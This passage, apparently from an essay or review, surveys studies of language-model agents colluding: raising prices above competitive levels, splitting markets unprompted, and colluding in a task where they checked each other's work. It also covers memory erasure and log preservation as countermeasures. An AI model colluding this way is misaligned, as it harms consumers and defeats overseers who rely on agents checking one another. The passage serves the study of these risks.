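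Language models can collude too. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which language-model agents set prices above the competitive level, and harmless-looking phrases in the prompt changed how far above. In another 2024 study, agents that sold several products divided the market among themselves without being told to. More recent work found that adding sellers reduced collusion, though not consistently. In one simulated market, a rule against collusion worked when the system enforced it but was unreliable when it was only in the prompt.

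Shorter memories are unlikely to prevent collusion on prices, since an agent that remembers only one round can still punish a price cut, and firms can often look up each other's current prices anyway. In October 2026, Cahyono reported that erasing all of the agents' memory ended collusion in a task where they checked each other's work, but erasing part of it often failed to. Erasing everything could also destroy the evidence, so an operator that suspects collusion should first copy the full log to a place the agents can't read.
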